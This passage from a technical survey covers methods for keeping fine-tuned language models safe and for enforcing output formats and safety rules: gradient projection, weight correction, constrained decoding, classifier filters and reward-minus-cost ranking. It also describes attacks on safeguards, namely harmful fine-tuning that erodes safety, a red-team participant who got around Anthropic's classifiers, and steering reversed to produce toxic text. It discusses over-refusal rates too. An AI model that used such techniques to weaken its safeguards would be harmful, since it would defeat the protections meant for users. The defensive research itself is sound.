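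In the main experiment, researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using 1,000 examples, some of which they had replaced with harmful ones. Each defence that used safety data had 100 safety examples. Lisa, one of the alternative defences, switches between training on the customer's data and training on the safety data, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous weights.

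| Method | Harmful replies, 5% harmful data | Harmful replies, 25% harmful data | Task accuracy, 25% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.0% |
| Mixed safety data | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.3% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 44.5% | 94.3% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.9% |

SafeGrad averaged 4.2% harmful replies across this model, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 28.2% for mixed data and 34.9% for Lisa. Task accuracy was about 94% to 95% for all three. The full SafeGrad method used about 3.8 times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning. A version that trains on target refusals instead of the original model's probabilities used about twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning. When 20% of the data were harmful, this version gave 11.7% harmful replies, compared with 4.4% for the full method.

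It is hard to tell how much of SafeGrad's protection comes from the projection. SafeGrad adds a safety gradient at every step, whereas safety examples mixed into the training data make up only about a tenth of it. The conflict that the projection removes is also small. With 25% harmful data, the cosine similarity between the task and safety gradients was −0.05, so the conflicting part was only 5% of the task gradient's length. On harmless data the similarity was 0.02, so the projection would usually have nothing to remove, and any protection must come mainly from the added safety gradient. A closer comparison would add the same safety gradient at every step without the projection.

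*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compares projection more directly with changing a penalty weight, as ways to stop safety training from making models refuse harmless requests. Halving the weight on harmful training examples reduced these refusals but lowered the models' scores on two safety tests from 0.96 and 0.98 to 0.86 and 0.88. Projection with an estimated refusal subspace, a small set of directions associated with refusing, reduced these refusals by a similar amount but kept the scores at 0.95 and 0.98.

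*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead protects the model's general abilities, by removing from each safety gradient the part that would disturb them. *NeuronGuard* (2026) randomly chooses whether to correct the task gradient or the safety gradient when the two conflict, so that it doesn't always favor the same objective. This loses SafeGrad's guarantee for each step. For example, if the task gradient is (3, −4) and the safety gradient is (0, 1), correcting the safety gradient gives (0.48, 0.36). The two gradients then sum to (3.48, −3.64), and a descent step using that sum still raises the safety loss.

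### Correcting weights compared with acting at inference

A company may want to repair a fine-tuned model without access to its training data. *ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this case that adds a correction to the weights instead of projecting them. The researchers fine-tune a safe model on harmful questions and answers, then subtract the resulting weights from the original ones to get a safety vector, which points from the harmful model back to the safe one. They scale this vector according to the size of the changes from task training, shrink it further in layers where it overlaps with those changes, and add it to the fine-tuned model.

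This method was compared with Safe LoRA and two inference-time methods, SafeDecoding and Self-Reminder, on a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned to write code. SafeDecoding changes token choice to favour safe replies, and Self-Reminder adds a safety instruction to the prompt. The code score is the share of programming problems solved, averaged over two tests.

| Method | Unsafe replies | Code score |
|---|---|---|
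| No defence | 80.2% | 67.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 4.8% | 53.7% |
| EnchTable, attention layers only | 2.9% | 63.2% |
| SafeDecoding | 49.7% | 53.1% |
| Self-Reminder | 27.7% | 43.3% |

The results favour weight-level correction on both measures. However, Wu and colleagues give the undefended unsafe rate as 63.1% when they discuss the inference-time methods, so the improvement from SafeDecoding could be 31 points or only 13. They also tested SafeDecoding and Self-Reminder only on code. *HyperSafe* (2026), a newer inference-time method for fine-tuned models, kept harmful replies to 0.1% or less on three tests with Llama-3-8B. Wu and colleagues used different tests, so the results can't be compared directly, but they show that the weak results of SafeDecoding and Self-Reminder don't apply to inference-time methods in general.

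Safe LoRA did badly outside the setting it was designed for. On a fine-tuned mathematics model, it reduced the average score from 59.7% to 3.0% and raised the unsafe rate from 47% to 58%. But on a Llama-3 chat model that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned for code with LoRA, it produced 2.7% unsafe replies and scored 58.6% on code, compared with 5.1% and 59.5% for EnchTable. Safe LoRA seems to work only when fine-tuning makes modest changes to a model that was already safe. When the changes are larger, projection may remove too much of the new skill.

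### Behaviour that the examples miss

All of these methods estimate what to protect from a sample of prompts or from the difference between two models. GuardSpace, the method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), restricts weight changes so that the model's internal activations on a set of harmful prompts stay the same. This protects the prompts in the set, but not necessarily others. Suppose a layer computes a weighted sum of two inputs, a harmful prompt gives it the inputs (0, 1), and fine-tuning changes the weights by (3, 4). The layer's output on that prompt would change by 4, but projecting the update to (3, 0) reduces the change to zero. Another harmful prompt, with inputs (0.6, 0.8), would still change the output by 1.8, because its inputs don't lie entirely in the protected direction.

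A provider's safety examples might cover weapons and fraud but not airline refunds. Fine-tuning on records of generous payments could then teach the assistant to refund more than the fare, and the projection would not be set up to block that change. The airline could add examples of overpayments, but it would have to anticipate the relevant cases.

Published tests can miss this problem. In the SafeGrad experiments, the harmful training data and the trusted safety data came from an expanded version of BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers, and the test prompts also came from BeaverTails. The low rate of harmful replies was therefore measured on prompts much like those in the safety data.

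There may also be no separate set of safety directions to find. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models, using weight differences much like Safe LoRA's. Projecting updates onto the main alignment directions made both useful and harmful training more effective. They then fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, and tried to remove the harmful part. For Qwen-2.5 3B, the mixture raised mathematics accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. A projection using half of the directions gave 65% and 1.69, which avoided a little over half of the added harmfulness but lost two thirds of the gain in mathematics.

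This result most weakens the case for a fixed subspace calculated from weight differences. SafeGrad instead computes a new direction from safety examples at every step, and also trains on those examples. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites earlier work which found that freezing the neurons most important to safety also generally fails to stop later fine-tuning attacks.

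Even a correct estimate can become outdated. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee et al., 2026) shows how training can start at a right angle to the safety directions and then turn towards them. Take the task loss 3x + xy, where changes in y affect safety. At (0, 0) its gradient is (3, 0), which seems harmless. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves x to −0.3, where the gradient is (3, −0.3), so the next step changes y. Under the paper's assumptions, this drift early in training grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the loss of safety at least as fast as the fourth power.

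The theorem describes gradient descent without projection. Removing the y component from each update would stop the drift in this example. But a fixed projection would still fail if the safety directions rotated as the weights changed, which Springer and colleagues expect in practice. *ASCENT* (2026) therefore recalculates these directions periodically during fine-tuning.

*SafeAnchor* (2026) tests a model over several rounds of fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on three subject areas in turn, the safety score of Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with plain LoRA and to 67.4 with SafeGrad, even though SafeGrad recalculates its safety gradient at every step. SafeAnchor updates its protected subspace after each round and retrains on safety examples when it detects a decline. It kept the score at 85.2, with task performance within 1.3 points of plain LoRA. Its lead over SafeGrad was 17.8 points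 on ordinary harmful prompts and 23.8 points on prompts with text added to defeat refusals.

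## Restricting the tokens a language model can write

As a model writes text, software can block each token that would break a formal rule, whereas projection corrects a numerical output after it is finished. This method, called constrained decoding, is a common way to make a model produce valid JSON or code that follows a language's syntax.

The developer writes the rule as a grammar, which defines the set of valid strings. A program called an engine reads the text so far with a parser and works out what may come next. Geng and colleagues set out the loop as follows:

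1. Update the parser with the latest token.
2. Compute the mask, which lists the tokens that could still lead to a valid string.
3. Get the model's probabilities for the next token, and set those of all tokens outside the mask to zero.
4. Renormalise, which means dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1.
5. Sample a token and append it. Stop if it is the end-of-text token, and otherwise return to step 1.

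Suppose the airline's schema requires a record with a single field, the refund, as a whole number of dollars. Ignoring optional spaces, the loop works like this:

| Text so far | Legal next tokens | Blocked, for example |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` | `Sure` |
| `{` | `"refund"` | `"amount"` |
| `{"refund":` | digits | `"`, `$` |
| `{"refund":3` | digits, `}` | `,` |
| `{"refund":340}` | end of text | everything else |

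In the third row, the model might assign a probability of 0.5 to a quotation mark, 0.2 to a dollar sign, 0.2 to the digit 3 and 0.1 to the digit 2. The mask removes the first two, which leaves a total of 0.3. Renormalising raises the probability of the digit 3 to 0.67 and that of the digit 2 to 0.33.

### Training for a format, then enforcing it

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-4o trained to follow complicated schemas matched the schema in 93% of the company's tests. Adding constrained decoding (masking) raised the figure to 100%. At 93%, 70 of every 1,000 refund records would break the schema, and the payment system might be unable to read them.

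The guarantee has exceptions. An output that reaches its maximum length can stop before the closing brace. OpenAI also lets the model depart from the schema to refuse an unsafe request, and the API marks these refusals so that the developer's program can recognise them. The airline's software therefore still needs code to handle replies that contain no record.

### Legal outputs the model would rarely have written

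Masking doesn't necessarily produce the legal output nearest to the one the model was writing. JSON Schema, the standard language for such formats, can set a maximum for a number, so the airline could cap the refund for a $300 ticket at 300. Suppose the model writes one digit per token and is heading for 340. The mask allows the 3 and then the 4, because $34 is a valid refund, but then blocks the 0, leaving only the closing brace. The customer gets $34, whereas a projection to the nearest legal output would have returned $300.

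Masking also changes the probabilities of complete outputs. Suppose the record needs a reason code, the only codes are `customs_delay` and `other`, and the customer has changed plans. Without masking, the model starts with `custom` 90% of the time, nearly always to write "customer changed plans", and with `other` 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations of `custom` are valid, but `other` is always valid. Masking allows both openings, so the model still starts with `custom` 90% of the time and then has to write `customs_delay`.

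Without a mask, the model would write `customs_delay` with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and `other` with probability 0.1. If the developer discarded every invalid output, `other` would make up 0.1/0.109, or 92%, of the remaining outputs. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines the goal as keeping the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid outputs the same with the constraint as without it.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect on Mixtral in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked the model for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. With masking, the first digit was 0 about half the time, which left 00000 as the only possible string. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%.

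### Looking ahead to the end of the string

Park and colleagues correct the distortion with a quantity they call expected future grammaticality. For a given opening, this is the probability c that the model would finish with a valid string if nothing constrained it. The correct probability of the next token is proportional to

P(token) × c(text so far + token).

In the example, c is 0.01 after `custom` and 1 after `other`, which gives the right shares of 8% and 92%. Ordinary masking replaces every c above zero with 1. Computing c exactly is impractical for long outputs because it requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations.

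The simplest alternative is to generate outputs without a mask and discard the invalid ones. This takes about nine attempts in the example, but it can take far more. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for test files for a database program, and only 2 of 500 outputs satisfied the grammar (*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, 2025).

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and sets c to 1 for every legal opening. After each sample, it uses the probability that the mask removed along the way to lower its estimates of c. In the airline example, the first `customs_delay` reveals that 99% of the continuations of `custom` are illegal, so the next sample has the right probabilities. In longer outputs, the illegal continuations may lie many tokens ahead, and each sample reveals only those along its own path.

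ASAp can therefore need thousands of samples. After 2,000 samples per problem, it was closer to the target than masking was on two of three task types, though it had barely improved on some problems. On one string-processing problem, 1,588 of its 2,000 answers were correct, compared with 12 for masking. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it gave 69 correct answers and masking gave 363, because masking happened to favour the likeliest answer.

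Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues keep every sample valid and improve it in steps:

1. Generate an output with ordinary masking.
2. Cut it at a random point and regenerate the rest, again with masking.
3. Accept the new version with probability min(1, r), where r = P(new) × q(old) / (P(old) × q(new)). P is the model's own probability for an output, and q is the probability that step 2 proposes it from the other one.
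4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Suppose each round regenerates the whole reason code. For a change from `customs_delay` to `other`, r = (0.1 × 0.9)/(0.009 × 0.1) = 100, so the algorithm always accepts it. It accepts the reverse change only 1% of the time. The share of `customs_delay` falls from 90% to 34% after ten rounds and 16% after twenty, and approaches 8% with further rounds. More rounds improve accuracy but take more generation time, so a developer can choose how many to run.

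Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, estimate c in advance. Their tool, SHIM, trains a small predictor on 1,000 outputs from the unconstrained model. The predictor uses the parser's current state and a candidate token to estimate how likely the output is to end up valid. During generation, SHIM multiplies each legal token's probability by this estimate. On 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, the gap to the target distribution was four to five times smaller with SHIM than with masking. The faster version of SHIM took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp.

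There is less evidence for other uses. Özgü and colleagues tested only four database queries, and ordinary masking remained the most accurate method on one of them. On the full grammar for these queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single sample, while SHIM took three to four seconds. SHIM also needs examples of valid outputs before it can learn to predict them. If only 0.4% of outputs are valid, as with the database test files, 1,000 outputs would include about four valid ones.

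A developer who can change the weights can also train the model with the mask in place. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes doing this through reinforcement learning, with rewards based on complete outputs. The model becomes less likely to write openings that force a poor ending, much as a network trained through a projection learns to allow for the projection's correction.

For many applications, ordinary masking is close enough. If the model already follows the format almost every time, c is near 1 for all likely tokens and the correction changes little. Training a model to follow a format is therefore still useful even when a mask guarantees the format.

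### Coverage of real schemas

The guarantee also depends on whether the engine supports the schema. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas for JSONSchemaBench, from sources such as function calls, server configuration files and public code on GitHub. Most tests used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which produced one output per schema. An engine failed if either preparing the schema or generating the output took more than 40 seconds.

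In the table below, "declared" refers to the schemas an engine accepts, and "empirical" refers to those for which its output complied. The GitHub Hard set contains schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

| Engine | Function calls, empirical | GitHub Hard, declared | GitHub Hard, empirical | GitHub Hard, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Guidance | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
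| Llama.cpp | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| XGrammar | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Outlines | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| OpenAI | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

For function calls, the unaided model complied 90% of the time, and the best engine raised that to 96%. On the hard schemas, Guidance roughly tripled the compliance rate but still failed more than half the time. OpenAI's figures come from its own, stronger model, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

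Timeouts count as failures, so a compliance rate of 0.69 doesn't mean that 31% of the accepted schemas led to invalid JSON. Timeouts explain most of the low score for Outlines. OpenAI's service instead rejected most hard schemas at the start. That is inconvenient, but a developer would notice the rejection while building the system and could simplify the schema.

### Engines that are too strict or too lenient

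An engine can also accept a schema but enforce the wrong rule. An over-constrained engine blocks some valid outputs, and an under-constrained engine lets some invalid ones through. If the schema allows any refund of zero or more, an over-constrained engine might block $12.50 and an under-constrained one might allow −$20.

Geng and colleagues tested for these errors with the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which has 45 categories of tests, each covering a feature of the language. For each schema, the engine had to be able to generate every valid example and block every invalid one. The table gives the number of categories in which each type of failure occurred at least once.

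| Failure | Guidance | Llama.cpp | Outlines | XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couldn't process the schema | 25 | 37 | 42 | 3 |
| Over-constrained | 7 | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| Under-constrained | 1 | 7 | 8 | 38 |

XGrammar accepted almost everything but let invalid outputs through in 38 categories. Enforcement in those cases is soft because compliance depends on the model, even though the engine reports no error. A developer can catch these failures by running an ordinary schema validator on the finished output.

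The scores date from January 2025, and a new version of an engine can change them. The company behind Outlines, .txt, describes a way to compare two engines without a prepared list of examples. The method looks for tokens that one engine accepts and the other rejects, lets the accepting engine finish the text, and validates the result. In one example, the schema requires a date, the text so far is `"2026`, and one engine accepts a slash. That engine then writes "2026/05/26", which is invalid because the format requires hyphens, so the other engine correctly rejected the slash. The method can misjudge a token if the accepting engine makes a separate mistake later, and it can't find errors that both engines share.

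### The time it takes to compute a mask

A simple engine checks every token in the vocabulary at every step, and Llama-3 has 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 has 262,000. On function calls in JSONSchemaBench, Llama.cpp and Outlines roughly doubled the time per token, from 15 to 30 milliseconds. Guidance reduced it to 6 milliseconds because it doesn't run the model when the grammar allows only one continuation. For example, once the refund record has begun, the engine can fill in the field name itself.

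*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong et al., 2026) moves most of the work to a preparation stage. A parser keeps a stack of structures that are still open, such as brackets. A token such as `}]` is legal only if the innermost open bracket is a brace and the next one out is a square bracket. The method works out in advance which stacks permit each token, then combines these conditions into a single classifier. During generation, the engine reads the stack once per step and looks up the complete mask.

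This approach computed masks up to 700 times faster than existing methods on programming languages and up to 30 times faster on JSON. Overall generation was nearly as fast as with an unconstrained model. Preparation can take a long time for complex grammars, so it is worthwhile only if the developer uses the grammar often or gets the prepared files from someone else.

Li and colleagues also report that Syncode, the engine on which Özgü and colleagues built SHIM, checks only the first two grammar units in each token. This shortcut saves time but lets some invalid tokens through, so speed comparisons between engines need to include compliance figures.

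### Whether a fixed format makes answers worse

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that format restrictions significantly reduce models' reasoning ability. The researchers tested five models on three reasoning tasks: solving school mathematics problems, tracking objects as people swap them, and joining the last letters of several names. Stricter formats generally lowered scores. Results on classification tasks were mixed, and limiting the possible answers sometimes helped.

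Some of the largest losses had little to do with blocked tokens. In JSON mode, an API setting that doesn't enforce a particular schema, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every reply to the letters task, so it answered without first working through the problem. An enforced schema can prevent this by requiring the reasoning field to come first.

In another test, prompting Claude 3 Haiku for a specific JSON schema instead of JSON in general reduced its mathematics score from 87% to 23%. The test used no mask, and about 60% of the model's JSON answers to these problems failed to parse, which is the kind of failure a mask prevents.

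In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt blamed the prompts. One prompt for the JSON condition told the model to "use the tool" without describing a tool or mentioning JSON. The researchers had also used a second language model to extract the final answers. On one set of recorded free-text replies, accuracy was 35% when a strict search pattern extracted the answers, 57% with the second model and 61% with Kurt's more flexible patterns. Kurt works for .txt, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but he published his code, and his criticism of the prompts is easy to check.

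Three sets of experiments compare answers with and without an enforced format on the same tasks. Tam and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's Structured Outputs, Kurt tested Llama-3-8B, and Geng and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with prompts based on Kurt's. Each cell gives accuracy without enforcement, then with it. The last column gives results for Guidance, the best of four engines.

| Task | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
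|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 94.6%, 91.7% | 77%, 78% | 80.1%, 83.8% |
| Tracking objects | 82.9%, 81.8% | 41%, 44% | 52.6%, 55.9% |
| Last letters | 83.1%, 86.1% | 73%, 77% | 50.7%, 54.0% |

None of these differences is larger than four points. For GPT-4o mini, rewording the prompt often changed the scores by about as much as enforcing the format did. Kurt's letters task had 150 questions, so its four-point gain amounts to six answers. On the same task, switching from a free-text prompt to a JSON prompt raised accuracy from 66% to 73% before he enforced the format. These results don't suggest that enforcing a format generally harms reasoning, and they are only weak evidence that it generally helps.

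*Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), an independent review of the dispute, accepts that the original study had major flaws but, as its title suggests, doesn't treat fixed formats as harmless. According to *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024), accuracy can fall significantly when the units of the grammar don't line up with the model's tokens. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write "89,000" but the number format doesn't allow a comma. The model might then write "890000", with the wrong number of zeros.

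The benefit also depends on the model and the grammar. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that when a constraint fits the target language well, it helps the small model Gemma-2-2B more than the larger Qwen-2.5-32B. A larger model makes fewer of the errors that a mask can prevent. All of these comparisons used models released in 2024 or earlier, so they may be a poor guide to the size of any effect in current models.

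Developers can avoid most of the risk to accuracy by letting the model reason before it has to follow the required format. When Tam and colleagues had models answer in ordinary language and then convert the answer to that format, accuracy was almost the same as for free text. The conversion takes an extra call to the model and occasionally introduces an error.

### Valid records with wrong contents

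A grammar can't verify that the fare on record is correct or that the customer has confirmed, and OpenAI warns that Structured Outputs doesn't prevent mistakes in the values. Checks on the payment request outside the model can catch some of these problems.

A format can cause a model to make a false statement. If the schema requires a number for the fare, the mask blocks "I don't know", and the model has to write some number even when every option has a low probability. The model then can't follow the airline's rule against stating uncertain fares. Allowing `null`, the JSON value for missing data, lets the model leave the fare out, but the mask can't ensure that it does so when it should.

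### Steering towards a meaning

Rules about tone or harm are harder to enforce token by token. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, give the example "he's got some attitude!", which is snarky even though none of its words is. No parser can say which next tokens would keep a reply polite, so their method, SConE, estimates this with a classifier:

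1. Take the most likely next tokens and draft a continuation for each with a small auxiliary model.
2. Score each draft with a classifier, such as one that estimates the probability that a text is non-toxic.
3. Use the slope of the classifier's score to estimate the average score of similar continuations.
4. Multiply each token's probability by its estimated score, then renormalise.

Because of the third step, the classifier doesn't have to score every possible continuation. For example, in one dimension, if the draft scores 0.8, the slope is 2, and similar continuations lie 0.05 further along on average, their estimated average score is 0.8 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.9.

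The last step applies the same correction as grammar-aligned decoding, but uses the probability of a non-toxic text instead of the probability of a valid string. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and estimated scores of 0.2 and 0.9. The products are 0.14 and 0.27, which normalize to new probabilities of 0.34 and 0.66. The riskier token is now less likely but still possible, which makes this soft enforcement.

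Ahmed and colleagues tested SConE with Llama-3.2-1B on 400 prompts, half of them toxic, and generated ten continuations of up to 25 tokens for each. Without steering, 37% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Generating several candidates and keeping the best-scoring one reduced this to 2.75%, and SConE reduced it to 0.25%, or one prompt. The text became somewhat less natural, as measured by how well a larger model predicted it. When the researchers reversed the goal, the same method produced toxic text for 94% of prompts.

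The same classifier steered the text and scored the results, so the 0.25% leaves out any toxic continuations it missed. Steering towards high scores may make such continuations more common.

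## Filtering and choosing among finished outputs

A parser can't detect whether a reply is dangerous or promises a customer something that the airline's policy doesn't allow. To catch these problems, developers train a second model to score the risk of each reply.

Developers can use the score in two ways. A filter blocks or replaces any reply whose score is above a threshold. A ranking method has the main model write several replies and releases the most helpful one that meets a safety limit. The less accurate the scores are, the less reliably either method enforces the rule.

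### Thresholds and rare harms

Suppose a filter estimates the probability that a reply makes an improper promise. It gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three replies that do, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to three acceptable replies. A threshold of 0.55 blocks two of the improper replies and none of the acceptable ones. Lowering it to 0.35 blocks the third improper reply but also one acceptable reply.

Even a small false-alarm rate causes many wrong blocks when violations are rare. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, a filter that detects 95% of harmful requests and flags 0.5% of harmless ones correctly blocks 950 requests, misses 50, and wrongly blocks 4,995. The table compares this filter with two improved versions.

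| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | 50 | 4,995 | 84% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 | 4,995 | 83% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 50 | 500 | 34% |

Raising the detection rate barely changes the share of blocks that are mistakes, while lowering the false-alarm rate reduces it greatly. If a company using the first filter closed the account of every blocked user, most of those users would have done nothing wrong.

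### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters for requests and replies about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how to build them:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language.
2. Have a language model write requests and replies of each kind, then vary them by translating and paraphrasing.
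3. Train one classifier on the requests and another on the replies, adding a pool of harmless text to reduce false alarms.

In one example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. To change a rule, the developer edits the list, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers, without changing the main model. An airline could use the same procedure to allow explanations of its bereavement fare and forbid promises of a discount after travel.

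The reply classifier updates its score after every token, estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful, and stops the reply if the score passes the threshold. Users can therefore read a reply as the model writes it, but they may have already read part of a harmful reply before the filter stops it. The surrounding software also has to act on the score, and during testing an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply.

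Anthropic's summary of *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 synthetic prompts designed to get around the safeguards. The model's own safety training stopped 14% of them, and adding the classifiers raised this to over 95%. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant.

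A filter's block rate on a fixed set of prompts is weaker evidence of how well it stops people who keep adapting their attacks. In a week-long public trial in February 2025, one of 339 participants found a single approach that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

The second generation of these filters reads each reply together with the request, since a reply can look harmless on its own. This takes more compute, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds a lighter first check that sends only suspicious exchanges to the main classifier. A false alarm at the first check therefore uses extra compute but doesn't itself cause a refusal.

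In an early version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second, which handled roughly 10% of traffic. Together they used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic. The final version replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations. The main model has already computed these, so the probe adds almost no compute. It sends 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, which reduces the total to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure.

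For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, so with a threshold of zero the system sends the reply even though the probe's score is above the threshold. Combining the two scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

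The paper compares four systems. It defines a serious failure as a single approach that gets harmful detail on more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost, first generation = 100 | Serious failures per 100,000 test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply filters | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Joint filter | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
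| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the main model's compute, compared with 23.7% for the original.

The other improvements are less certain. In the table's comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the earlier study. The final system's failure rate is based on one failure in 198,000 queries, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.8 per 100,000, which is above the first generation's measured rate.

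The 0.05% refusal rate means that the filter refuses 500 requests in a million. If 1,000 in a million were harmful, as in the earlier example, a filter that detects 95% of them would refuse at least 950. So either requests for help with these weapons are rarer than in that example, or the filter misses many of them.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Because a filter is separate from the model, a company can offer the same model under different rules. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Building the stricter version by changing the weights, as EnchTable does, would mean testing and maintaining a second model.

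A filter can also replace an answer instead of refusing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when the models launched in June, the safeguards sent requests on some topics to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic warned that it would sometimes affect harmless requests. Users whose harmless requests are redirected get a weaker answer, which is less frustrating than a refusal.

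Anthropic has changed the safeguards several times since. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the company had added a new classifier by July. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology.

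The safeguards also affect harmless work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a personal blog post about Anthropic's published results, paddo (2026) notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that reacted to unrelated tasks.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 stopped 55% fewer requests in early tests than those on the previous version, and that Anthropic considers them no weaker. Both can be true. The first filter in the base-rate example blocks 5,945 requests. If its false-alarm rate fell from 0.5% to 0.17%, it would block about 55% fewer and still catch the same 950 harmful ones. Raising the threshold would also reduce the number of blocks but would let more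 harmful requests through, so a count of blocks should be reported with a detection rate.

### Ranking replies by reward minus cost

With best-of-N sampling, the model writes N replies and the system releases the one with the highest score. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), from July 2026, adds a safety limit to this procedure. It uses the same objective as Safe RLHF but does not change the model's weights. A reward model scores the helpfulness r of each reply, a cost model scores its harmfulness c, and the system releases the reply with the highest r − λc.

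Suppose the model has written three replies.

| Reply | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | **5** | 2 | −4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4 | **3** | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | **2** |

Reply A wins when λ is below 0.5, B wins between 0.5 and 2, and C wins above 2. To choose λ, the developer sets a budget for the average cost and runs a calibration:

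1. Collect a set of prompts and sample several replies to each.
2. For a trial value of λ, give each reply a weight of e^((r − λc)/β), where β controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.
3. Compute the weighted average cost. If it is over budget, raise λ, and if it is under budget, lower λ.

If the three replies were the whole calibration set, with β = 1 and a budget of 1, the average cost would be 1.21 at λ = 1 and 0.56 at λ = 2, so the right λ must lie between 1 and 2. The midpoint, λ = 1.5, gives an average cost of 0.81, which is stricter than necessary, and continuing to halve the interval leads to a λ of about 1.23. The search is reliable because the average cost never rises as λ increases.

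*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* used a calibration set of 2,000 prompts with 20 replies each. The researchers repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples, which took about two minutes, and as a precaution used a value near the top of the resulting range.

Ranking can only choose among replies that the model writes, which limits how strict the budget can be. Safe replies have negative costs in these experiments. For Llama-3.2-3B, an average cost of −4 required a multiplier of 0.6, −4.25 required 1.7 and −4.5 required 17.4. No multiplier could achieve −5. Fine-tuning, unlike ranking, can make rare safe replies more common.

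### Results against fine-tuned models

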